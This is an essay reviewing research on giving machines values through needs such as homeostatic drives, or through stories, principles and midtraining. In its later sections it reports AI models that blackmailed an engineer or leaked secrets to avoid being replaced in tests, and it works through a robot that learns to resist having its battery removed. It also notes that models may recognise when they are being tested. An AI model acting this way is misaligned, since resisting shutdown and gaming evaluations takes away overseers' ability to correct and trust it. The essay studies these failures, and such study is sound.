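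Man and Damasio want to build vulnerable robots partly from soft materials, with sensors throughout that can detect a tear or a squeeze. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that feelings, in their account, are signals that something needs repair, so a practically indestructible robot doesn't need them. They expect vulnerable robots to work better in changing surroundings and to be useful for studying consciousness. Their paper is a proposal, and even if a robot protected its torn arm, that would not show that it felt pain.

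### Reward as the reduction of a need

Homeostatic reinforcement learning gives needs a mathematical form. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward that its designer has defined. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead calculate the reward from the state of the body. If hᵢ is the current level of something the body regulates, such as energy or water, and hᵢ* is its ideal level or set point, the total need, or drive, is

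D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m determine how steeply the drive grows as the body moves away from its set points. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an agent has an energy level of 60 and a set point of 100, and each meal adds 20. With n and m both equal to 1, the drive is the distance from the set point. The first meal reduces the drive from 40 to 20, so the reward is 20. The last column shows the rewards with n = 4 and m = 2, where the drive in this case is the square of the distance.

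| | Energy | Distance from 100 | Reward | Reward with squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | | |
| First meal | 80 | 20 | 20 | 1,200 |
| Second meal | 100 | 0 | 20 | 400 |
| Third meal | 120 | 20 | −20 | −400 |

With squared distances, the first meal is worth three times as much as the second, just as food is more rewarding to a hungry animal. The agent also avoids risk. At an energy level of 60, a guaranteed meal is worth 1,200, while an even chance of two meals or none is worth 800 on average. One need can also reduce the value of meeting another. If the agent is also 60 units short of water, the value of the first meal falls from 1,200 to about 317.

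Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises these rewards also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time, provided that it gives later rewards less weight. If it weights all rewards equally, the total depends only on the start and end points. An agent whose energy goes from 60 to 80 to 100 earns 20 + 20 = 40. One whose energy falls from 60 to 10 and then recovers to 100 also earns −50 + 90 = 40, though a real animal might have starved. If rewards one step later count for only 90% as much, the totals are 38 and 31, and the agent prefers the safer route.

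Such agents can also act before a need arises. In one experiment, animals received alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive signal each day. Over eight days, the drop in temperature disappeared. On the ninth day, the animals got the signal without the alcohol and their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that learned to do the same, because warming up early kept its temperature closer to the set point overall.

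More recent agents have more complicated bodies and surroundings. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes simulated agents that learned to move their whole bodies because they had to reach food, though nobody had rewarded them for moving. The approach has also worked on a real robot. In another project, an agent made up of a separate learner for each need coped better with a complex environment than a single learner did.

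These agents don't need a designer to reward each useful action, but someone still has to choose the set points. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes a method that pursues homeostasis without a specially designed reward signal, but it also takes the ideal state as given. Under the original formula, an agent with too much energy would work to get rid of it, so the paper also describes a version in which only shortages count. The third meal would then be worth 0 instead of −20. It is hard to see why a machine would care about its energy in a deeper sense than a chess program cares about winning, if both are trying to improve a number that a programmer chose.

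### Does vulnerability make the difference?

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) argue that a need is more than an arbitrary number if it affects the machine's own ability to function. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits. Seeing a digit from 0 to 4 could lower the network's learning rate, which controls how much it changes after each example, and seeing a digit from 5 to 9 could raise it. They compare the network to someone who has to tell coffee from beer and also needs to drink one or the other now and then to stay suitably alert.

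After every hundred images, the network could accept or reject the current digit's effect on its learning rate. It decided by testing two copies of itself on recent images, one with the changed rate and one with the present rate. The researchers also kept swapping the labels of two digits, so that what the network had learned became wrong. With few or no swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the vulnerable one. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, the ordinary network did little better than guessing, while the vulnerable one kept improving.

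The advantage may have little to do with vulnerability. A network that can change its learning rate should cope better with a changing world than one that can't, and the study did not compare its network with standard methods that adjust the rate automatically. In the published outline of the program, the change in the learning rate also depends on the digit the network predicts rather than the digit it was shown. Mistaking a 9 for a 0 therefore doesn't have the kind of unexpected effect on the network that mistaking beer for coffee would have on a person.

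### Another agent's hunger

A machine that looks after itself might still do nothing for anyone else. Yoshida and Man tested this in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) with a simulation based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner that cannot get any itself. Each agent's energy is high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step, and the simulation ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

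The researchers compared possessors that had no information about the partner's energy with possessors that did. Neither kind learned to share. In a third version, the partner's need became part of the possessor's own:

D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner)

These possessors learned to pass food and sustained both agents. Possessors with both this coupling and information about the partner's energy were more selective, passing food more often when that energy was low.

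In a harder version, the possessor had to carry food along a strip of five squares and infer the partner's energy from an outward signal, a little like a facial expression. Both agents turned their energy into signals in the same way, so the possessor could learn to interpret its partner's signals by practising on its own. Pairs lasted 356 steps on average when the possessor received only this information, 2,147 when its drive included the partner's drive, and up to 2,812 with both.

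The experiment shows that having needs and knowing about another's needs are not enough to make an agent help. But the helpful agents helped because the researchers had built the partner's welfare into their reward. The researchers could have removed D(possessor), the term for the agent's own needs, from the formula. The agent would then have had no hunger of its own to satisfy and would have eaten only to stay able to feed its partner. Having its own needs helped an agent interpret its partner's signals, though labelled examples might have worked equally well.

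A creature's own needs can even make it less likely to help others. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which hunger made mice less inclined to free a trapped companion.

### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain, and they burn themselves or break bones without noticing. Studying them is a natural way to test whether someone has to have felt pain to care about it in others. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied about a dozen of them in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). The patients rated the pain in verbal descriptions of painful situations much as other people did, and were about as likely to infer pain from people's faces. But when they watched videos of injuries in which nobody winced or cried out, they gave lower and more varied pain ratings than other people did, and found the scenes less upsetting.

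Among the patients, but not the other participants, those with more emotional empathy judged the pain to be worse. The researchers concluded that people do not necessarily need normal experience of pain to recognise it and feel for someone in pain, but that without that experience they may greatly underestimate the pain when there are few emotional clues.

Danziger's group later scanned the brains of a similar group of patients. *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in doctors, reports that seeing pain activated the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex in the patients as well as in other people. These regions also respond to a person's own pain, so researchers had taken their activity as a sign that people simulate the pain they see. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* suggests that the patients may instead rely on deliberately taking the other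 person's perspective, or that these regions respond to anything important.

Experiments that temporarily reduce people's own pain have had mixed results. According to its title, one paper found that hypnosis reduced the brain's response to other people's pain. However, *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* describes a preregistered study in which 45 people received a fake painkilling gel on the right hand. The gel reduced pain in that hand, but not empathy for people with injured right hands.

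Ordinary people also sympathise with pains they cannot have. In Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, the neuroscientist Marco Loggia asks how people can empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail, or how a man can empathise with menstrual pain. Presumably they draw on other unpleasant experiences, as do Danziger's patients, who have never had a toothache but know fear and grief. Like people born blind, these patients show that someone can do without one kind of experience, but they don't show that a machine could do without any.

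### Knowing and caring

People with psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness and a lack of remorse, show the opposite pattern. They feel hunger and pain, and many are good at working out what other people want. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked 109 prisoners to sort actions into those that would be wrong even without a rule against them, such as hitting someone, and those that are wrong only because of a rule or custom. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately they sorted the actions. Earlier studies had found that psychopaths could not make this distinction, but prisoners in those studies may have called everything seriously wrong to make a good impression. The 2012 test made this harder by telling prisoners how many actions belonged in each group.

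In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues compared 18 psychopathic offenders with 26 other people as they watched videos of hands caressing, hitting or rejecting one another. The offenders showed less activity in brain regions involved in experiencing such interactions first-hand. When the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the videos felt, the difference became much smaller. The offenders could apparently empathise to some extent but usually did not.

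It is hard to argue that understanding suffering leads to caring about it. To cheat a lonely widower, for example, a confidence trickster has to know what he hopes for. The evidence on psychopathy also counts against the idea that having needs of one's own is enough to make someone care about other people's. Danziger's patients can care about pain they have never felt, while some people who know pain well are indifferent to it in others. Caring seems to depend on a motive that makes another person's suffering matter.

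### Concepts as tools for gaining reward

Three writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, have proposed ways in which human values might depend on needs. Kaj Sotala first argues that people and animals develop concepts largely as tools for getting reward, so their concepts group together situations that call for similar actions or lead to similar results. He gives the example of a Google DeepMind program that learned to play the video game Space Invaders. The program had similar representations for positions from which it predicted similar scores, even when they looked quite different on the screen.

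Sotala thinks this can explain how people adapt their values to new situations. Owning land once seemed to include control of the space above it. When aeroplanes arrived, people had to decide whether pilots needed every landowner's permission, so they weighed what owners would lose against what everyone would gain from flying. He also notes that people come to value things for their own sake after associating them with reward. A boy whose parents praise him for sharing his toys may keep sharing when nobody is there to praise him.

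If Sotala is right, a machine with very different rewards might form different concepts from ours, and apply a word like "harm" to new cases in ways we would find bizarre. But he acknowledges that people also form concepts just by noticing patterns. The language models that Xu, Zhang and colleagues studied support this qualification, since they learned concepts much like ours by predicting text, without anything like human rewards. Rewards may affect what a machine does with a concept more than whether it can learn it.

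### Innate social drives

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks experience cannot produce human-like values without the right innate drives. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns throughout life. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives shaped by evolution. These drives make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Some also underlie compassion, friendship, a sense of fairness and spite.

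On this view, raising an AI in a loving family would not be enough to make it kind. People who raised chimpanzees or wolves with great affection have sometimes been terribly injured by them, and no upbringing would have any effect on a rock. Experience also shapes values, since children from different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life, but it can do so only by acting on drives. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to learn how human social drives work and build suitable versions into machines. *Social drives 1* suggests that this could also help explain human personality and mental health.

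His proposal concerns future systems that learn as the brain does. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he says that language models are not the threat he is working on. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he starts with a brain-like AI that pursues its reward with callous indifference to people and considers what its designers should change. An AI with hunger but no social drives would be no better.

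Byrnes's view fits the evidence on early brain damage and psychopathy better than the simple argument about needs does. It also separates social drives from bodily needs, which Damasio combines, because an engineer could in principle give a machine a social drive without a body that can starve. But nobody knows how the human drives work in enough detail to copy them. Byrnes also warns that a machine with such drives would still differ from people in its abilities and upbringing, so its builders couldn't assume that it would behave as people do. Even in people, ordinary social drives don't guarantee good behavior, since people who had them have kept slaves.

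### The values of the body

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that AI alignment concentrates on what people say or choose, although the brain makes up only about 2% of the body's weight and is unaware of most of what happens in the rest of it. The body regulates its blood pressure, fights infections and destroys cells that might become cancerous. Miller calls these goals "embodied values" and thinks AI systems should take them into account. In one of his examples, a teenager with anorexia asks an AI assistant to help her avoid food while her heart is close to failing. In another, a woman training in jujitsu tells a robot to attack as hard as it can, and the robot needs to know how much force her elbow can take, which she couldn't tell it in words.

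These examples show that a helpful machine needs to know a great deal about bodies, but not that it needs to have one, and Miller's point is mainly about whose interests the machine should serve. It is also debatable whether a liver has values. Miller compares the body's regulation to a thermostat, which has a goal in the sense that it keeps a room at a set temperature, but hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to stop a thermostat from reaching its goal. The body's regulation matters to the teenager because she will suffer or die if it fails. In other cases, Miller accepts that a person's wishes should prevail, as when someone in great pain with a terminal illness wants to die while their body keeps working to stay alive.

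His proposal raises a difficulty for supporters of homeostatic machines. If regulation is enough for values, then livers and thermostats have them too, and giving a machine values is easy but not very important. If values also require feelings, a robot that keeps its battery charged may have no values.

### The risks of giving a machine needs

A machine that must keep itself intact has a reason to resist anyone who wants to switch it off. Suppose a robot has an energy level of 80 and a set point of 100, and an engineer removes its battery. If the robot's program treats this as a fall in energy to 0, its distance from the set point rises from 20 to 100, which gives a reward of −80. The robot would therefore learn to prevent the removal if it could. Its designers could make an exception for shutdown, but Man and Damasio want the machine's needs to reflect its actual survival, and every such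 exception moves it further from their proposal.

Man and colleagues recognise the danger of machines built for self-preservation, and suggest giving them more feelings so that they can understand others' self-interest and empathise with them. But in the experiments with food, the agent holding the food gave its partner's need only half the weight of its own. If need is measured as the square of the energy shortfall, a robot 20 units short would give 20 units to someone 80 units short, but not to someone 40 units short. Its designers could increase the weight, but they would then have to decide how much the robot should sacrifice, and for whom.

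Sharing someone's distress also doesn't reliably lead to helping them. A man upset by the sight of a beggar can relieve his distress by giving the beggar money or by crossing the street. An agent that estimates its partner's need from an outward signal could reduce its own drive by feeding the partner or by interfering with the signal. A machine caring for an elderly woman might learn to keep her smiling when it should call a doctor.

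If the machine really felt its needs, people might also owe it moral consideration. Leaving it without power overnight could be cruel, and so could training it through thousands of simulated injuries. A company that built a million such robots so that they would care about its customers would also have created a million beings that could suffer. It could try to avoid this by giving the robots drives without feelings, but no one knows how to tell whether a drive comes with feelings. Those who think values require feelings would also say that robots without them still didn't care about the customers.

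## Can a machine learn values from represented experience?

A company that builds robots without needs can still try to teach them values from records of how people treat one another, such as stories and demonstrations. The practical test is whether the robots choose well in situations their training didn't cover, which is a separate question from whether they care about anyone.

### Six ways to teach that sharing is fair

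Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, argue that a machine as versatile as a person would need several kinds of moral knowledge, because people use several. They match six kinds of memory to six kinds of ethics, and each kind of memory to a way of communicating. A lesson that sharing is fair could use all six:

| Memory | Kind of ethics | A lesson about sharing |
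|---|---|---|
| Episodic (particular events) | Judging a case by similar past cases | The teacher acts out a quarrel over the last slice of cake |
| Sensorimotor (sights, feelings, movements) | Mirroring what someone else feels | The teacher shows the face of the child who got none |
| Declarative (stated facts) | Reasoning from principles | The teacher explains that people with equal claims should get equal shares |
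| Procedural (skills) | Good habits | The teacher divides toys every day, and the machine copies this |
| Attentional (what to notice) | Noticing that a moral question has come up | The teacher points to a child standing apart with nothing |
| Intentional (goals) | Managing one's own aims | The teacher admits to wanting the biggest slice and says why someone else should have it |

Goertzel and Pitt warn against teaching a machine about the abstract nature of justice before it has had to share. The machine would have "ungrounded declarative knowledge", which it could not easily connect to anything it sees or does. After dividing toys many times, it could connect the principle to those cases. Goertzel had earlier made a similar point about the word "give", which children learn while handing things over.

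The teacher's conduct also matters. If the teacher praises sharing and then keeps the best toy, the machine's memory of the event conflicts with the rule. Goertzel and Pitt think the machine should ask about such conflicts, since the answer may reveal a subtlety, such as the toy being a birthday present. They also want teachers to explain their praise and blame.

They planned to try this by having human players teach computer-game characters controlled by their AI system, OpenCog, but they report no results. The plan also relies on OpenCog starting out with the goal of winning the teacher's approval, which the lessons don't supply. Without some such goal, a machine could remember all six lessons and still keep the cake.

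### False memories of a family

According to Goertzel and Pitt, human empathy has roots in infancy, including touch between parents and children. Even an accurate digital copy of a human might therefore have psychological and ethical difficulties, because it never had a family. They mention in passing that its builders might implant false memories of a family, "and experiment with the ethically questionable consequences".

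They don't say what those consequences would be, but some are easy to imagine. Suppose a machine remembers a grandmother who taught it to share the plums from her tree. The memory might make it more generous, but its builders would have lied to it about its own past, and they presumably want it to value honesty too. If it learned the truth, it might distrust them and perhaps the lesson as well. If it had feelings, it might also grieve for a woman who never existed. It could not have agreed to any of this, although children don't agree to their upbringing either.

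Builders can avoid the lie by marking the memory as fiction or as someone else's. The machine would then know about the grandmother the way a reader knows about a character in a novel. This might weaken the lesson, but people learn from novels, and some researchers have used stories to teach machines values.

### Turning stories into rewards

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology designed a system called Quixote to teach machines values through stories. Their paper *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) gives the example of a robot that has to pick up a prescription as fast as possible. If the robot is rewarded only for speed, it will learn to rob the pharmacy. Quixote would reward it for behaving like the protagonist of a story about going to the pharmacy, who waits in line and pays.

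The method starts with many short stories about the same activity, which an earlier program, Scheherazade, could gather from people online. Software groups sentences with similar meanings into events, discards sentences that fit no group, and works out the orders in which the events can happen. The result is a graph of acceptable ways to carry out the activity. Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in *Learning from Stories*, describe how Quixote turns these into a tree that branches wherever the stories diverge. The agent then learns by trial and error, and earns a reward whenever it performs the next event on its branch:

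reward = 10 × (share of stories that include the event)

If 90% of the stories mention paying, for example, the agent earns 9 points for paying. It loses a point for anything else. The tree also records how far the agent has got, so the agent can't collect points forever by walking in and out of the bank.

Harrison and colleagues tested this in Pharmacy World, a simple grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent could buy medicine or steal it. It needed a prescription for the stronger drug, which required a medical examination that failed a quarter of the time. After 200,000 practice runs, the agent bought medicine rather than stealing it. It went to the clinic, withdrew money, bought the stronger drug and went home. If the clinic gave it no prescription, it tried the doctor, and if that failed too, it bought the weaker drug.

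However, the researchers wrote all 213 stories for this test themselves and matched the events to the agent's actions by hand. The test shows that the rewards work when every story is a good example and fits the agent's world, but not that a program could pick out good conduct from ordinary fiction. The agent also learned how to behave at a pharmacy without learning what is wrong with theft, so the same training would not stop it from robbing a bakery. The method rewards whatever the stories contain. A later version, *Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016), used crowdsourced stories to train agents in a simulated bank robbery.

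*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) argues that stories may not be detailed enough to teach complicated behaviour such as driving. Quixote partly avoids this problem because the agent works out for itself how to get from one event to the next. *Story Shaping* (2023) describes a related agent that rewards itself for visiting places, finding objects and doing things that appear in a story. People could see the difference in the agent's behaviour, and it still completed its tasks.

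Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) wanted something more general than a guide to one activity. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, they used *Goofus & Gallant*, an American comic strip in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so the examples were already labeled as good or bad. They took 1,387 sentences from the strip, replaced the two names with pronouns, and trained a language model on half of them. The model correctly classified conduct in the other half 90.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% before training. Twenty people averaged 81.8%. The model is unlikely to have understood manners better than they did, so it had probably also learned some of the comic writers' habits.

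Frazier and colleagues then tested the model on plot summaries from other fiction, where it did adequately without further training. They labeled the test data by asking people whether each action would be surprising in its context. This measures what is normal, which is often different from what is good. For example, dividing treasure honestly is good, but it might be surprising in a story about pirates.

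### Shared concepts before shared values

A machine can also go wrong because it misunderstands what people value. When someone pours juice from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one, young children tend to think there is more of it. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concept Alignment* that a child and an adult might therefore struggle to agree on a fair division of juice, even if both want equal shares, because they disagree about what makes two amounts equal. Rane and colleagues argue that people and AI systems likewise need to share concepts before they can share values. They mention a program that had learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures, so a rule to protect wolves would have led it to protect snow.

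Conversation alone may not reveal such mismatches. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, a brief stage in a rabbit's life, or an attached part of a rabbit, all of which fit what the linguist has seen. Rane and colleagues think people mostly understand one another because they have similar experiences. One person may think of a sweet red apple and another of a sour green one, but their ideas are close enough for a conversation about apples. The researchers hope pictures and interaction will give machines some of the same common ground.

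A machine can't respect a wish it misunderstands, but people seem to start learning values before they finish learning concepts. A girl learns what "fair" means partly from her brother's protests when she takes the bigger slice. Shared concepts are also not enough to make someone respect another person's wishes, since a con artist shares nearly all of his victim's concepts.

### Testing whether human-like concepts help

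In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested whether a machine learns people's values more easily if it represents similarities among actions the way people do. Suppose a robot steals some candy and its owner scolds it. If the robot represents stealing a bicycle as a similar action, it can avoid that too without trying it first.

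The mathematics is simplest when the machine knows the scores of two actions, y₁ and y₂, and has to predict the score of a third. If c is the similarity of the new action to each of the others, and s is the similarity between those two, the prediction is

ŷ = c(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + s)

Suppose the known scores are −2 and −1 on a scale from −3 (very bad) to 3 (very good), with c = 0.6 and s = 0.5. The prediction is then −1.2. A machine that puts c at 0.3 predicts −0.6, so it rates the new action half as bad. An error of the same size in s, putting it at 0.2, changes the prediction less, to −1.5. It therefore matters most whether the machine relates *new* actions to familiar ones as people do.

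In the main experiment, people rated the morality of 50 actions from 0 to 100 and judged how similar the actions were. Twenty language models supplied their own similarities. The researchers gave each model's similarities to a simple learning program, which had 1,000 turns to choose among 25 of the actions and received a reward close to the human rating of the action it chose. The program then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each model.

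Programs with more human-like similarities earned higher ratings and chose fewer actions that people had rated below 50, both while learning and when they faced new actions. The result held for nine of the ten qualities tested, including honesty and fairness. For the tenth, how difficult an action is, human-like similarities gave no significant advantage on new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on the person doing the action.

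Two further tests support the result. When the reward was the number of characters in an action's description, human-like similarities were no longer the best choice, so they aren't better for every learning task. In over 2,300 simulated runs, the researchers corrupted the similarities by varying amounts. Performance fell as the corruption increased, and with enough of it the programs did worse than one that ignored similarity.

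The similarities came from language models, so they reflect how people write about actions. The models did not carry out the actions or undergo their effects. The program's goal also came from the human ratings. The experiment shows that human-like concepts help a program learn what people approve of when its goal is already to gain their approval.

### The same examples, different values

Quine's problem also applies to values, since a single choice can express many of them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, demonstrated this with two copies of a small language model. They trained one copy on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that explained the same preferences by an attachment to America. They then trained both on identical conversations that expressed preferences such as cream cheese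 over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy tended to prefer cheaper things in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

The same record of what someone did can therefore teach different values, depending on what the learner already believes about the person's reasons. Weltman's scene with the vase has the same ambiguity.

The researchers then tested a scenario closer to a real danger, in which a model handles a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The principles they taught the model draw on Buddhist ideas about impermanence and explain, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The table shows how often two models misbehaved.

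| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the principles, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The demonstrations were short conversations with no email and no threat of replacement, so the models had to apply what they had learned to a very different situation. Neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone worked nearly as well as the two together. But the documents may mainly reduce the need for demonstrations, since Qwen3 also came close to zero without the documents when it had many more demonstrations that included reasoning.

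### Rules or reasons?

Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared three versions of the principles. All had the same five rules. One version added nothing, another broke each rule down into more detailed ones, and the third explained the reasons for each rule. The two longer versions were equally long, and the amount of training was the same for all three. Both additions made the models behave better. They differed more in how often a model twisted its own rules to justify doing harm:

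| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| More detailed rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that reasons also make demonstrations more effective. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. The researchers wrote thousands of scenarios with similar temptations, had Claude respond to them, and kept only the responses in which it resisted. Training on these only reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI and to be honest, and removed the instruction before training. Claude resisted in these responses too but discussed the ethics of its choice more often, and training on them reduced misconduct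 to about 3%. The pattern was similar when every training set had 8,000 examples.

A third set of data worked even better. In these examples, a person asks for advice about a dilemma, such as a security engineer who wonders whether to let software defend a power grid without waiting for human approval. Claude only helps the person think it through and faces no temptation itself. This set reduced misconduct to about 1% with 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas the temptation data needed about 85 million to do as well. The quality of the advice was crucial. Misconduct was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave.

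These results favour giving reasons over giving bare examples of good behaviour, but they don't show that abstract principles work better than particular cases, because every piece of advice concerned a case involving a person who had something to lose. This is fairly close to Goertzel and Pitt's recommendation of a teacher who deals with real situations and explains each judgement, but Claude learned the principle and the cases in words, without first having experiences such as sharing toys.

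### Stories about well-behaved machines

Stories can also include reasons, because a narrator can report what a character thinks and feels. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude had learned from science fiction how an AI in a dramatic situation is supposed to behave, so they had a model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution. None was specifically about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories clearly reduced misconduct. In another experiment, they added about 12,000 stories that described a character's inner life, including how it set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. This reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with training on the other documents alone. Training on a large mixture of stories and documents about the constitution reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

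If good stories improve behaviour, bad ones might make it worse, and many stories feature murderous computers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four language models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of imaginary situations. For some models, about 1% of the training text consisted of millions of invented documents, including news reports, research papers and science fiction. These documents covered the situations in one group of questions but not those in the other. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

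| What the model read | Situations covered | Situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text and documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text and documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. That is encouraging, because a machine never trained on text about cruelty would be poor at recognising it. All four models had the same further training to make them helpful and safe. Afterwards, when reminded to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained only on ordinary web text. Surprisingly, the model given extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after this training. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier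 to train out of a model that has learned to represent it clearly, and Goofus may be useful for the same reason.

Later experiments suggest that the effect of good examples is less reliable. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained a larger model on 230,000 of the same documents. One version was trained on documents about good AIs, a second on documents about bad AIs, and a third on neither. All three were then trained on mathematics, programming and other reasoning, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, though closer together. On a wider range of conversations, the first two versions mostly behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models worked as agents, the versions did not differ significantly on average.

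One explanation OpenAI considers is that documents about good and bad AIs both draw a model's attention to misbehaviour. This makes Anthropic's results harder to interpret, because Kutasov and colleagues compared a model trained on their first set of stories with one trained on none. Part of the benefit could have come from training on any text about AI and ethics. A third model trained on equally long stories about badly behaved AIs would have helped to settle this. The two companies' results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI used different documents and deliberately left out safety training, but they show that training a model on stories about good AIs doesn't guarantee that it will behave well.

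### Passing tests and having values

A model can learn to behave well on a test without learning to behave well elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues saw something like this when they trained models on temptations that closely resembled the test. Misconduct on the test fell, but the models did worse on a broader assessment than the model trained on advice. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on such temptations, almost never committed blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in very different situations.

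A model that can describe good values may also fail to act on them. In Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents that described its supposed good qualities, then on conversations that demonstrated them. Their early models could list the qualities before they reliably showed them. The conversations improved behaviour on all the safety tests, and the documents improved it on most of them. But examples that were each sensible could together teach a habit without the judgement about when to use it. When the researchers tried to teach the model to ask for clarification of vague requests, it started asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?".

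Other findings raise doubts about whose values a model has learned. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when Kutasov and colleagues asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The models seem to have learned a good deal about a character called Claude without always adopting that character's views. Similarly, a machine with false memories of a generous grandmother could know what she would do and still not do it.

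Researchers can test whether a model's values are stable by changing the wording, applying pressure, or tempting the model in new ways. Google DeepMind had another model argue with Gemini over five turns and change tactics as it went, because some faults, such as giving in whenever a user objects, can't appear in a single answer. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents and examples lasted through further training by trial and error. These are good signs, but the tests cover only situations someone thought of. They are also less informative if a model can tell it is being tested, and OpenAI warns that reading about misbehaving AIs might make models better at detecting tests.

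### Is it the experience that helps?

The Anthropic stories show that descriptions of a character's thoughts and feelings can change how a model behaves. This isn't evidence that a machine can learn values from experience, because the stories are text that a language model wrote about events that never happened to anyone. They represent human experience only indirectly, through what that model had learned from people's writing. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which part of the stories matters, and that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have the same effect.

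None of these experiments compares stories with essays of the same length that give the same reasons, so they can't separate the effect of the episodes from the effect of the reasons, which are declarative knowledge. The evidence so far is stronger for reasons, but most of it comes from combining them with examples.

The experiments on language models also leave out much of Goertzel and Pitt's scheme. The models read about dilemmas and practised answering them, which roughly covers the declarative, episodic and procedural rows of the table, but they didn't watch anyone's face. So the results don't show whether a film of the child who got no cake would teach a machine anything about fairness that a good paragraph about her wouldn't.
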